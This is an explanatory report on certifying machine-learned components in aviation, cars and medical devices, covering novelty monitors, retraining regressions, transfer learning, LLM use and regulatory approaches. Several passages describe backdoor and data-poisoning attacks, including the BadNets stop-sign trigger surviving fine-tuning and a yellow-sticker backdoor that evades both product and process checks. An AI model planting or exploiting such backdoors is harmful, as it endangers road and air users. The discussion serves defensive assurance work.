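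Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs usually start with the network's own confidence, which is unreliable. Anh Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2015 that networks could assign more than 99% confidence to patterns that were unrecognisable to people. Later methods examine the network's internal responses or train a separate model of what normal data look like. They work much better on obviously strange images than on plausible ones. OpenOOD v1.5, a large comparison published by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues in 2023, measured how often a detector ranks an unfamiliar photograph as stranger than a familiar one. One of the best methods did so about 96% of the time when the unfamiliar photographs were very different from the training data, and about 78% when they resembled it. Guessing would give 50%. On the road, the dangerous cases are more likely to resemble the training data, such as a person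 in unusual clothes.

In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data, although detection is possible under narrower conditions. Developers therefore have to say which kinds of unfamiliar input a monitor is meant to detect, and test it on those.

False alarms limit the usefulness of even a good detector. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of such frames while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. Over 10,000 frames, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one correct one. Requiring several alarms in a row removes many isolated false alarms but not persistent ones, such as SMIRK's repeated rejection of the construction worker.

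That case also shows that a network can be right about an unfamiliar input, since SMIRK's pedestrian network usually identified the worker correctly. Networks also make many mistakes on familiar images. Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches rather than by how many unusual images it recognises. By that measure, rejecting the worker would have counted against SMIRK's monitor, whereas a test of unfamiliarity alone could have counted it as a success.

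## Does the evidence carry over when a model is retrained or built on a pretrained one?

A test score, a formal proof and a record of failure-free hours all describe one set of weights, and retraining replaces those weights. Companies retrain for good reasons, such as correcting a bad batch of labels or adding night-time images. If none of the old evidence carries over, fixing a known fault costs nearly as much as certifying the system again, and a company may prefer not to fix it.

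### Why the retest has no boundary

When engineers change ordinary software, they do an impact analysis. They start from the edited lines, follow the variables and function calls that depend on them, and retest what they reach. For example, if they raise the oil-pressure warning limit from 25 to 26 psi, the change can affect the warning light but not the fuel pump, because no pump code uses the result of the oil-pressure check.

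In a neural network, every training example can influence every weight, and nearly every weight can influence every output. An analysis of what a change could affect therefore has to cover the whole model. David Sculley and colleagues at Google summed this up in 2015 as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

The oil-light network shows how a sensible repair can do damage. It failed when only sensor 1 read low, so suppose the team adds records of that situation and retrains. In the enlarged dataset the pressures are either both low, both healthy, or low at sensor 1 alone. Sensor 1 now predicts the right answer every time, and training may settle on weights that favour it:

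*h*₁ = max(0, 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂)
*h*₂ = max(0, 0.6*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂)

| Situation | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Old network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors low | 5 | 5 | Light on (right) | Light on (right) |
| Only sensor 1 low | 5 | −10 | Light off (wrong) | Light on (right) |
| Only sensor 2 low | −6 | 5 | Light on (right) | Light off (wrong) |

The new network behaved worse when sensor 2 failed alone, even though the new records contained nothing about that case. An engineer who retested only the corrected case would have approved the network.

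Developers can easily rerun a stored test set on a retrained model, but they cannot replay evidence that is harder to collect, such as hours in service. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, logs 25,000 hours a month. If the maker retrains every month and restarts the count each time, it can never use the rule of three to claim better than one failure in about 8,300 hours, however many years the fleet drives.

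### Better on average, worse on some inputs

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old stop-sign detector is right on 96% of its 10,400 internal test images and the retrained one on 97%. The new model makes 104 fewer errors, but it could have done so by fixing 304 old errors and introducing 200 new ones. If most of the 200 are on images of half-hidden signs, the car may have become more dangerous even though the detector's score went up.

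Sijie Yan and colleagues found in 2021 that new image classifiers produce negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model got right, even when the new model is clearly more accurate overall. Yuqing Xie and colleagues reported the same that year for models that process language. A retrained model can also behave differently when the training data stays the same. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test sets but differed on harder ones, including eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

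Developers can reduce negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) by training the new model to imitate the old one on inputs the old one handled well. They can also combine several models, which requires more computing power in the car. Neither method guarantees a limit on the flips that remain. A rule that the average score must not fall is too weak for a safety function. An acceptance test for a retrained model should also count negative flips separately for each hazard, and someone should examine the ones that matter.

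### The FDA's change control plan

Medical device regulation has the most developed alternative to requiring a new approval for each retrained model. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

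A plan for software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might contain these entries, which are invented:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Described changes | Retrain on X-rays from more hospitals; accept images from a second make of X-ray machine |
| Test protocol | Keep the test images away from the developers; release a version only if it finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs overall and 88% in every age group; tell hospitals which version they have |
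| Impact assessment | More false alarms could delay other patients, and images from the second machine could make the software worse on the first, so test each machine separately |

Retraining the same software to find tumours would change its intended use, so it would need a new application.

Under the plan, the manufacturer reruns the whole protocol after each retraining, with a pass mark it set in advance, so it doesn't need to predict which behaviours the retraining will disturb. How well the plan works therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the protocol.

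A good protocol can become less reliable with repeated use. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. A protocol that lets each version be one percentage point worse than the last would also allow a ten-point loss over ten updates. To prevent both problems, a plan can limit the number of attempts, require fresh test data, and compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

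In February 2020, before the law existed, the FDA accepted an early plan for Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed that such plans should be focused and bounded. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well the updates have worked, because a change made under a plan needs no new marketing submission and so produces no new FDA decision for them to read. The public record contains more about the plans than about the updated models.

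### What aviation does instead

EASA bans learning in operation, but its proposed rules allow offline retraining, and a manufacturer can also follow an FDA change control plan while doing all its retraining offline. The difference is that the FDA can agree to a series of future versions in advance, while EASA's proposal treats each new model as a separate controlled change.

For models that already have approval, EASA describes in its 2024 concept paper how much of the earlier evidence an applicant can reuse. The answer depends on what changes:

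| Change | EASA's example | Requirements and data | Training and checks on the trained model | Conversion and checks on the deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Revise the ODD's boundaries and prepare data for them | Keep the choice of model, repeat the rest | Repeat nearly all |
| Application | A model that detects aircraft now has to detect drones | Repeat all | Repeat all | Repeat all |
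| Development environment | The developers move to a newer version of the training software | Keep nearly all | Repeat all | Repeat all |
| Onboard computer | The model runs on new hardware | Keep most | Keep all | Repeat all |

In the third row, the data and requirements stay the same and only the training software is newer, yet EASA wants the applicant to repeat every learning objective. A new compiler has a comparable effect on ordinary code, but the source code stays the same and its reviews still apply, whereas retraining a network may change its weights.

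EASA's list has no row for the most common case, adding data to fix a fault. In a note above the list, EASA says only that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted". The installation row seems the closest match because it involves new data and a new round of tests.

Aviation has some grounds for being stricter. A pilot has seconds to notice a bad output, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray again, and a faulty update could reach every aircraft of a type within days. But slow approval also keeps known faults in service for longer. European design organisations can already approve minor changes themselves, so an agreed plan might define in advance which retrained models count as minor changes. Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not require systems that keep learning to be reassessed for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment. However, EASA's proposal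 implements a section of the Act that does not include this provision.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), drawing on published work and expert interviews, finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or left to developers and operators. It proposes extending existing certification processes to include monitoring for drift (a gradual change in a model's inputs or outputs) and oversight of retraining. The framework is conceptual, so it gives no figures on how many regressions such oversight would catch.

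According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real inputs to gather data. A company could run a retrained runway detector beside the approved one during real flights, without showing its output to the pilot, and record every disagreement. Each disagreement could be a negative flip, where the approved version is right and the retrained one is wrong. The comparison will not reveal mistakes that both versions make.

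### Starting from a truck's weights

Many developers use transfer learning, which means fine-tuning an already trained model instead of starting from random weights. Hawkins justifies starting a car's stop-sign detector from an autonomous truck's network by arguing that the driving scenes are "sufficiently similar" for both vehicles. By this argument, the truck's weights are close to the ones the car needs, and training is faster without compromising the safety requirements.

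Similar scenes are a good reason to expect faster training but a much weaker reason to expect safe behaviour, because the truck's developers also chose labels, cameras and test sets. Their labellers may have boxed only the visible part of each sign. A truck's camera also sits higher than a car's. If the centre of a stop sign is 2.5 metres above the road, a truck camera at that height sees it level, while a car camera at 1.3 metres looks up at it by 3.4 degrees from 20 metres away. Hawkins's data requirement on relevance applies to "all images used" and mentions how the camera is mounted, but the example checks it for the 52,000 German images and not for the truck's.

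Fine-tuning on good data may correct such differences, but developers cannot assume it will. Gu and colleagues, who built the BadNets stop-sign backdoor, also adapted their network for American signs to Swedish ones. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by an average of 25% when the trigger appeared. In 2022 Hadi Salman and colleagues found that unintended biases from pretraining can also persist, even when developers deliberately remove them from the fine-tuning data.

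If the truck data are available, the team can apply its five data requirements to them and search for overlap with the verification set. If they are not, it has to replace that evidence with other checks:

- Record the verification images after the truck model's training ended, so that none of them can have been in its training data.
- Train a second detector from random weights on the same 52,000 images, and examine every image on which the two disagree.
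- Test directly for flaws the truck project could have introduced, such as short boxes on half-hidden signs.

The second check is realistic for a dataset of this size. Kaiming He and colleagues showed in 2018 that object detectors trained from random weights could match pretrained ones after longer training, even with only about 10,000 images. But Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2019 that pretraining made image classifiers more robust and improved their uncertainty estimates, so a ban on reused weights could make some systems less safe. None of the three checks rules out a well-hidden backdoor in the truck's weights, so the company has reason to reuse models only from suppliers it trusts.

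### How this differs from bought-in software

Safety standards have long dealt with software that somebody else wrote. IEC 61508 lets engineers show that the original development followed the standard, show that the software is proven in use, or assess it afterwards and fill the gaps. DO-178C holds bought-in software to the same objectives as new software, but lets engineers reverse-engineer missing documents, such as the design and low-level requirements, from the code.

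Nobody can work back from a network's weights to a reliable list of its training images or to the instructions the labellers followed. Code can be reverse engineered because it contains its design, but the closest thing the truck model had to a design was its dataset. EASA allows reverse engineering when a model has to move up an assurance level, but for training data the applicant would need the original records.

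ISO 26262 also allows an argument from past use, but for a component at ASIL D it requires about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. Even if the truck model had such a record, the record would apply to its original weights, which fine-tuning changes. A developer could keep those weights fixed and add new layers after them, but the record would still come from use in trucks.

For transfer learning, EASA asks applicants to repeat practically all the objectives for data, training and conversion, and to give special attention to the original model's versions, documentation and quality assurance. They must also analyse whether that model suits the new function and prepare to deactivate any functions they do not need. Deactivation is harder in a learned model than in ordinary software, where engineers can block the route to an unused function. A car maker can discard the truck detector's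 output for loading bays, but it cannot separately switch off the weights that recognise them, because those weights also help to recognise signs.

As written, the data objectives concern the datasets for the new training, so an applicant might meet them while knowing little about the data used to train the original weights. It would be reasonable to require more at higher assurance levels. A good test on independent data might be enough at level D, but at level C the applicant should have the original data or a comparison with a model trained from scratch.

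### Models with no stated conditions of use

These difficulties are much greater for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Its developer trained it on text from much of the web and did not define an operational design domain. The stop-sign detector's six features gave 1,728 combinations, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and no list of parameters describes them well enough for an assessor to judge coverage.

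A company can still define an ODD for the function it builds. Suppose it uses a language model to sort air traffic control messages into 20 kinds of instruction. It can list the accents, noise levels and types of message the function must handle, have the surrounding software reject any output that is not one of the 20, and measure the error rate on recordings made after the model's training ended. But it cannot use the ODD to check the original training data, which someone else collected for no particular purpose.

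A supplier can also update a model without the company's involvement. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, a commercial model. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. A safety function therefore needs a fixed model version that the supplier cannot replace or withdraw, preferably running on the company's own hardware.

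### What EU disclosures supply

The training-data summary that the EU requires for a general-purpose model must identify the model's versions, the kinds of data and the size of the datasets, according to PYMNTS. For scraped text, it must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of data collected. If a developer scraped a million domains, 900,000 could go unnamed. These could easily include small sites, and an attacker might need only a few hundred documents to plant a simple backdoor.

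The AI Act also requires these developers to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits, the type and origin of its data, and how they selected the data. A voluntary code of practice adds commitments for the developers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. This commitment requires developers to assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report turns these requirements into a checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries.

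| Source | What a company building a safety function learns | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data | Versions, kinds of data, dataset sizes, named datasets and the largest web sources | The smaller sources, the individual documents, and whether its own test data were among them |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Capabilities, limits, and the type, origin and selection of the data | The data themselves, and error rates within its own ODD |
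| Code of practice | Assurance that a signatory has assigned responsibility for large-scale risks | Anything about performance in the particular function |

These documents are useful for choosing a supplier, but none is nearly as detailed as the lineage record of a single batch of images. The legal boundary between supplier and user does not help much either. According to the testing company DEKRA, guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning for a cockpit would normally use a tiny fraction of that, so the company would not take on the original developer's duties. It would still be responsible for the safety of its own product, with much less information about the model than the original developer has.

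### Proposals for safety-related uses

EASA's 2026 concept paper brings large language models into its scope. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 3 would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. It says that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any task, cannot currently be certified. This could still allow a general-purpose model to be used for a specific job, provided the applicant assures the model for that job rather than for its full range of abilities.

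The easiest jobs to justify are those where something else checks every result. In its paper for the September conference of Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says that an AI tool may not need qualification, the process of showing that engineers can rely on it, if they fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on unchecked output, the tool needs qualification to match the risk. A language model could therefore draft tests for the oil-light program, since an engineer can compare each test with the requirement. If the model decided whether the program had passed and nobody checked, it would need qualification, and the missing training data would matter again.

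Several current projects are close to this boundary. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, lists finalists in an EASA competition, including a system that analyses safety reports and another that helps engineers through certification requirements. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports that documentation and pilot assistance are the first two uses Airbus has in mind for its agreement with the French AI company Mistral. A reviewer on the ground may catch errors in documentation. Pilot assistance is harder to defend because the pilot may have neither the time nor the information to check an answer. EASA warns in its conference paper that people may trust a system too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

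*Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) proposes connecting a language model to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, because a model on its own may lack information about recent safety directives and cannot show where a recommendation came from. If a recommendation links to its source, a safety engineer can check whether the directive contains the limit the model gave. This restores traceability for the fact but not for the model's behaviour, as the model could still pick the wrong directive or leave out an exception.

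Tests of general knowledge give some idea of how much checking such systems need. *Pre-Flight* (2026) put 300 multiple-choice questions on airport operations and aviation rules to a range of models. The best model, released in 2026, answered 82.7% correctly, up from roughly 75% for the best in early 2025. Aviation professionals scored about 95% in a small, informal quiz. The benchmark is for uses that are not safety-critical, and even there the best model got 52 questions wrong. With 300 questions, the margin of error is more than four percentage points. The questions are public, so later models may have trained on them. A company that wanted to use such a score in a safety argument would have to write new questions and keep them secret.

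## What have regulators accepted so far, and where do they disagree?

The machine-learned function with the clearest record of agreement with an aviation regulator is one that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins Aerospace, the avionics company that developed it, chose it because it was simple, and it is much simpler than a language model.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the altitude at which an airliner will burn the least fuel, which depends on conditions such as its weight and the wind. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed far more computing. Collins engineer Kyle Ford said that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" and that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

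The FAA and Collins used an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle how to handle something that existing guidance does not cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence. Collins submitted a white paper covering the network's design, intended use and operational design domain (ODD). It also described how Collins had collected and curated the training data, which tools and settings it had used for training, and how the trained model had performed in tests. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules, and they recorded the agreement in the approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only a small part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax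 its demands.

The agreement covers only a means of compliance, which comes before certification and entry into service. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report any airline using the network in flight.

It was an easy case for several reasons, none of which applies to a runway camera. The function is at level D, where DO-178C sets 26 objectives, compared with 62 at level C. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) shows that an ML project can meet the level D objectives even though the standard fits ML poorly. Bad advice would usually waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. The older method of calculation also gives developers a reference answer for any flight condition, so they need no human labellers. A developer could compare the network with the older method on three million random flight conditions. If the network's answer were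 acceptable every time, the rule of three would put its error rate below one in a million for conditions drawn the same way. An outsider would also have few chances to poison data that the company calculates itself.

Meeting even the next assurance level up may require developers to change the design. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a system for reading airport signs that the same researchers had already shown to comply with level D. To reach level C, they use two different neural networks. This helps only if the networks rarely fail together, which is doubtful if they were trained on the same images.

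### Which approvals followed?

EASA's first approval of an AI system seems to be late. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency's AI programme manager said its framework would allow it in 2025 to certify a system that assists a human operator. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

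A leading candidate for certification was PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne that looks for drones, gliders and aircraft without transponders. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, written by Daedalean, says that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 and that EASA reviewed the system at the same time. In June 2025, the trade publication AIN (2025) reported that the regulators had completed two of four audits of the level C system and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation.

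There is no sign that this changed in the following year. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities names no approved system, and neither does Ryan's article on the agency's AI conference that month. Neither document was meant to list approvals, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

Whether PilotEye would be the first also depends on what counts as AI. The FAA cites ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, as an existing use of machine learning. But the standard versions for airliners use a fixed table of results rather than a neural network, and engineers can check the table entry by entry.

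It is unclear which road-vehicle components hold certificates to ISO/PAS 8800. Private testing companies issue the certificates, not ISO, and a certificate may cover a company's development process without covering any particular component. Because ISO/PAS 8800 lets each company set and defend its own targets, a buyer would also need to know which function, operational design domain and error rates the assessor had accepted.

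Regulators have approved cars with learned components without this document. In December 2021, three years before ISO published it, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which can drive the car in slow motorway traffic. Systems of this kind use neural networks to interpret camera images. The authority applied a United Nations regulation that combines tests of the vehicle with an audit of the maker's safety documentation. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator has to approve such a component before sale.

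### Rules first or projects first?

EASA is writing general rules before it approves many systems, while the FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes any. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA points out that existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. It applied these regulations when software first entered aircraft, and it expects them to be adequate for models that do not learn in service. But it accepts that the more detailed software guidance is inadequate, because developers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements.

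The FAA plans to fill this gap gradually. Once several issue papers have covered similar uses of AI, it plans to turn the results into position papers and later into advisory circulars, which describe accepted ways of complying. It scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 and gave no date for the circulars. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, although the agency may already have issued final papers. This approach bases the rules on real products, but each issue paper applies to only one project, so the next applicant may have to argue many of the same points again.

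EASA also sets special conditions for individual projects when applicants come to it before its rules are ready. One of these, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, falls under the rules for small aeroplanes and refers applicants to the first concept paper for advice. Public comments on the general rules, NPA 2025-07, closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them.

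Both agencies begin with low-criticality models that do not learn in service, and both require new assurance work for each retrained version. In 2024 the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the joint standards committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

### Should the evidence come from the process or the product?

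The main disagreement concerns the joint committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Like EASA's concept papers, it sets objectives for each stage of development. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about this emphasis on the development process and wants more attention to the model installed on the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence.

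The small oil-light network shows what these can reveal. Its training records never showed the two sensors disagreeing, and it can fail when they do. Suppose its developers test it on 3,000 more records of the same kind:

| FAA characteristic | What it measures | Result for the oil-light network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Perfect |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | Correct when the sensors agree; the fault appears only if someone tests them disagreeing |
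| Expected error | Error rate when the model is in use | No errors in 3,000 records |
| Level of confidence | Statistical confidence in the output | 95% confidence that the error rate on such records is below 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | Change in output after a small change in input | Low: a change of 1 psi in one sensor never changes the network's score by more than 1 |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Fails: no record has one sensor low and the other healthy |

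Data completeness, a property of the data rather than the finished model, gives the clearest warning. EASA's objectives would also require developers to look for this gap. EASA requires measured performance as well as process records. Both agencies therefore want some evidence of each kind, but they differ over how much weight to give development records.

The best argument for product evidence is that a good process can produce a bad model. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers, and got copies that behaved differently on hard inputs. The process records for those copies would have been almost identical. Formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks found counterexamples in 47 of 186 checks, and nobody could have found them by reading a development log. In an FAA presentation, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing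 AI Systems*, Pham (2025) argues that a component's requirements come from the system around it, however the component is developed, so verification should not depend on the development method either. AIA, the American aerospace trade association, likewise wants the same safety requirements for systems that do the same job. Such rules would also take longer to become outdated. The joint committee has worked since 2019, and the first issue of its standard will cover only supervised learning.

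Better tools could strengthen the case for product evidence. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* proposes describing the ODD to a verification tool as a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points. A separate range for each input would include impossible combinations, such as a fully loaded aircraft at its highest altitude, and a tool could report faults there that never matter. A convex hull can exclude many of these combinations.

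Supporters of process evidence can reply that a measurement is only as reliable as the data behind it. Leakage between the training and test sets makes the measured error too low, and examining the finished model does not reveal it. Tests also cannot establish very low failure rates, so for the rarest failures aviation has always relied partly on evidence of how developers built the software. Without development records, developers cannot find every other model trained on a faulty batch of labels.

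These arguments support asking for both kinds of evidence. The FAA did so with Collins, whose white paper described the data and training as well as the test results. It is less clear how much process evidence the FAA would want for a camera system at level C, where tests can establish much less. If the FAA and EASA give different answers, a company that sells in both the US and Europe may have to do much of the work twice. In June 2026, the two agencies announced that their leaders would hold regular reviews to track certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

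### What would each approach miss?

Suppose one supplier provides both the training and test images for a stop-sign detector, and some of the images show stop signs with a yellow sticker, falsely labeled "speed limit". A model that learned this backdoor would score higher on precision because its outputs would match the false labels. A sensitivity test with small disturbances would not reproduce the sticker. The stickered images would also make the data seem more complete by adding examples of partly hidden signs.

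Process evidence could miss the same attack. The files would match their hashes, the training and test sets would share no images, and repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor. But the lineage records would show that both sets came from one supplier, and an assessor could ask for test images from another source. EASA's security objectives also require applicants to consider poisoning, although the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not. Pham asks developers to protect the integrity of their data for future audits, which does not help if the data was already poisoned when they received it. Process evidence is therefore somewhat stronger here, but a clean-label attack spread over several suppliers could defeat both approaches.

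Both approaches can find an untested operating condition if someone has listed it. If the ODD includes fog and the dataset has no foggy images, a data completeness check will show the gap. An unlisted condition is much harder to find. Suppose a network meant to spot other aircraft would mistake a traffic cone for a helicopter. Few engineers would think to list traffic cones as an operating condition, so the developers could meet every process objective without noticing the omission. More tests of the usual kind would only make them more confident in an error rate that doesn't account for traffic cones.

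Trials in real conditions give product evidence a small advantage, because testers may encounter a condition that nobody listed. The chance is low if the condition is rare. If it occurs on average once in 1,000 flying hours, a 300-hour trial has about a 26% chance of including it.

With NASA and industry, the FAA has been studying a broader approach to such problems, based on three "overarching properties" that a system should have. Intent means the developers have defined the right behaviour, correctness means the system behaves as defined, and innocuity means anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A hidden backdoor violates innocuity, and neither measured error nor complete development records can rule one out.

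The table compares the main proposals from aviation, the car industry, general industry and the University of York:

| Proposal | Legal force | Scope | Highest criticality allowed | Lineage requirements | Treatment of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, which special conditions can apply to a project; general rules proposed | Aviation models that do not learn in service | Level C for aircraft | Reproducible trace to an origin the applicant defines | Identify the risk, reduce it, and show that the protection works |
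| SAE International and EUROCAE's draft ED-324/ARP6983 | None yet; regulators could accept it as a means of compliance | Supervised learning before service, in aircraft and air traffic systems | Level C for aircraft | Covers how developers collect, prepare and divide data | Left to a separate report |
| FAA roadmap and issue papers | Existing regulations bind; each project agrees its own means of compliance | Aircraft models that do not learn in service, for now | No fixed limit, but low criticality first | No general rule; Collins described its data and training | Not among the roadmap's research topics |
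| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | AI systems in road vehicles | No limit | Traceability is one of the properties a dataset should have | Data integrity is another such property |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative only | AI in, around or used to design safety functions in any industry | No limit by level, but no accepted route for Class III technology | None binding | None binding; its successor considers security threats |
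| York's AMLAS | Voluntary | Mainly supervised learning before service, in any industry | No limit | Developers log how they collected and processed data | No separate stage |
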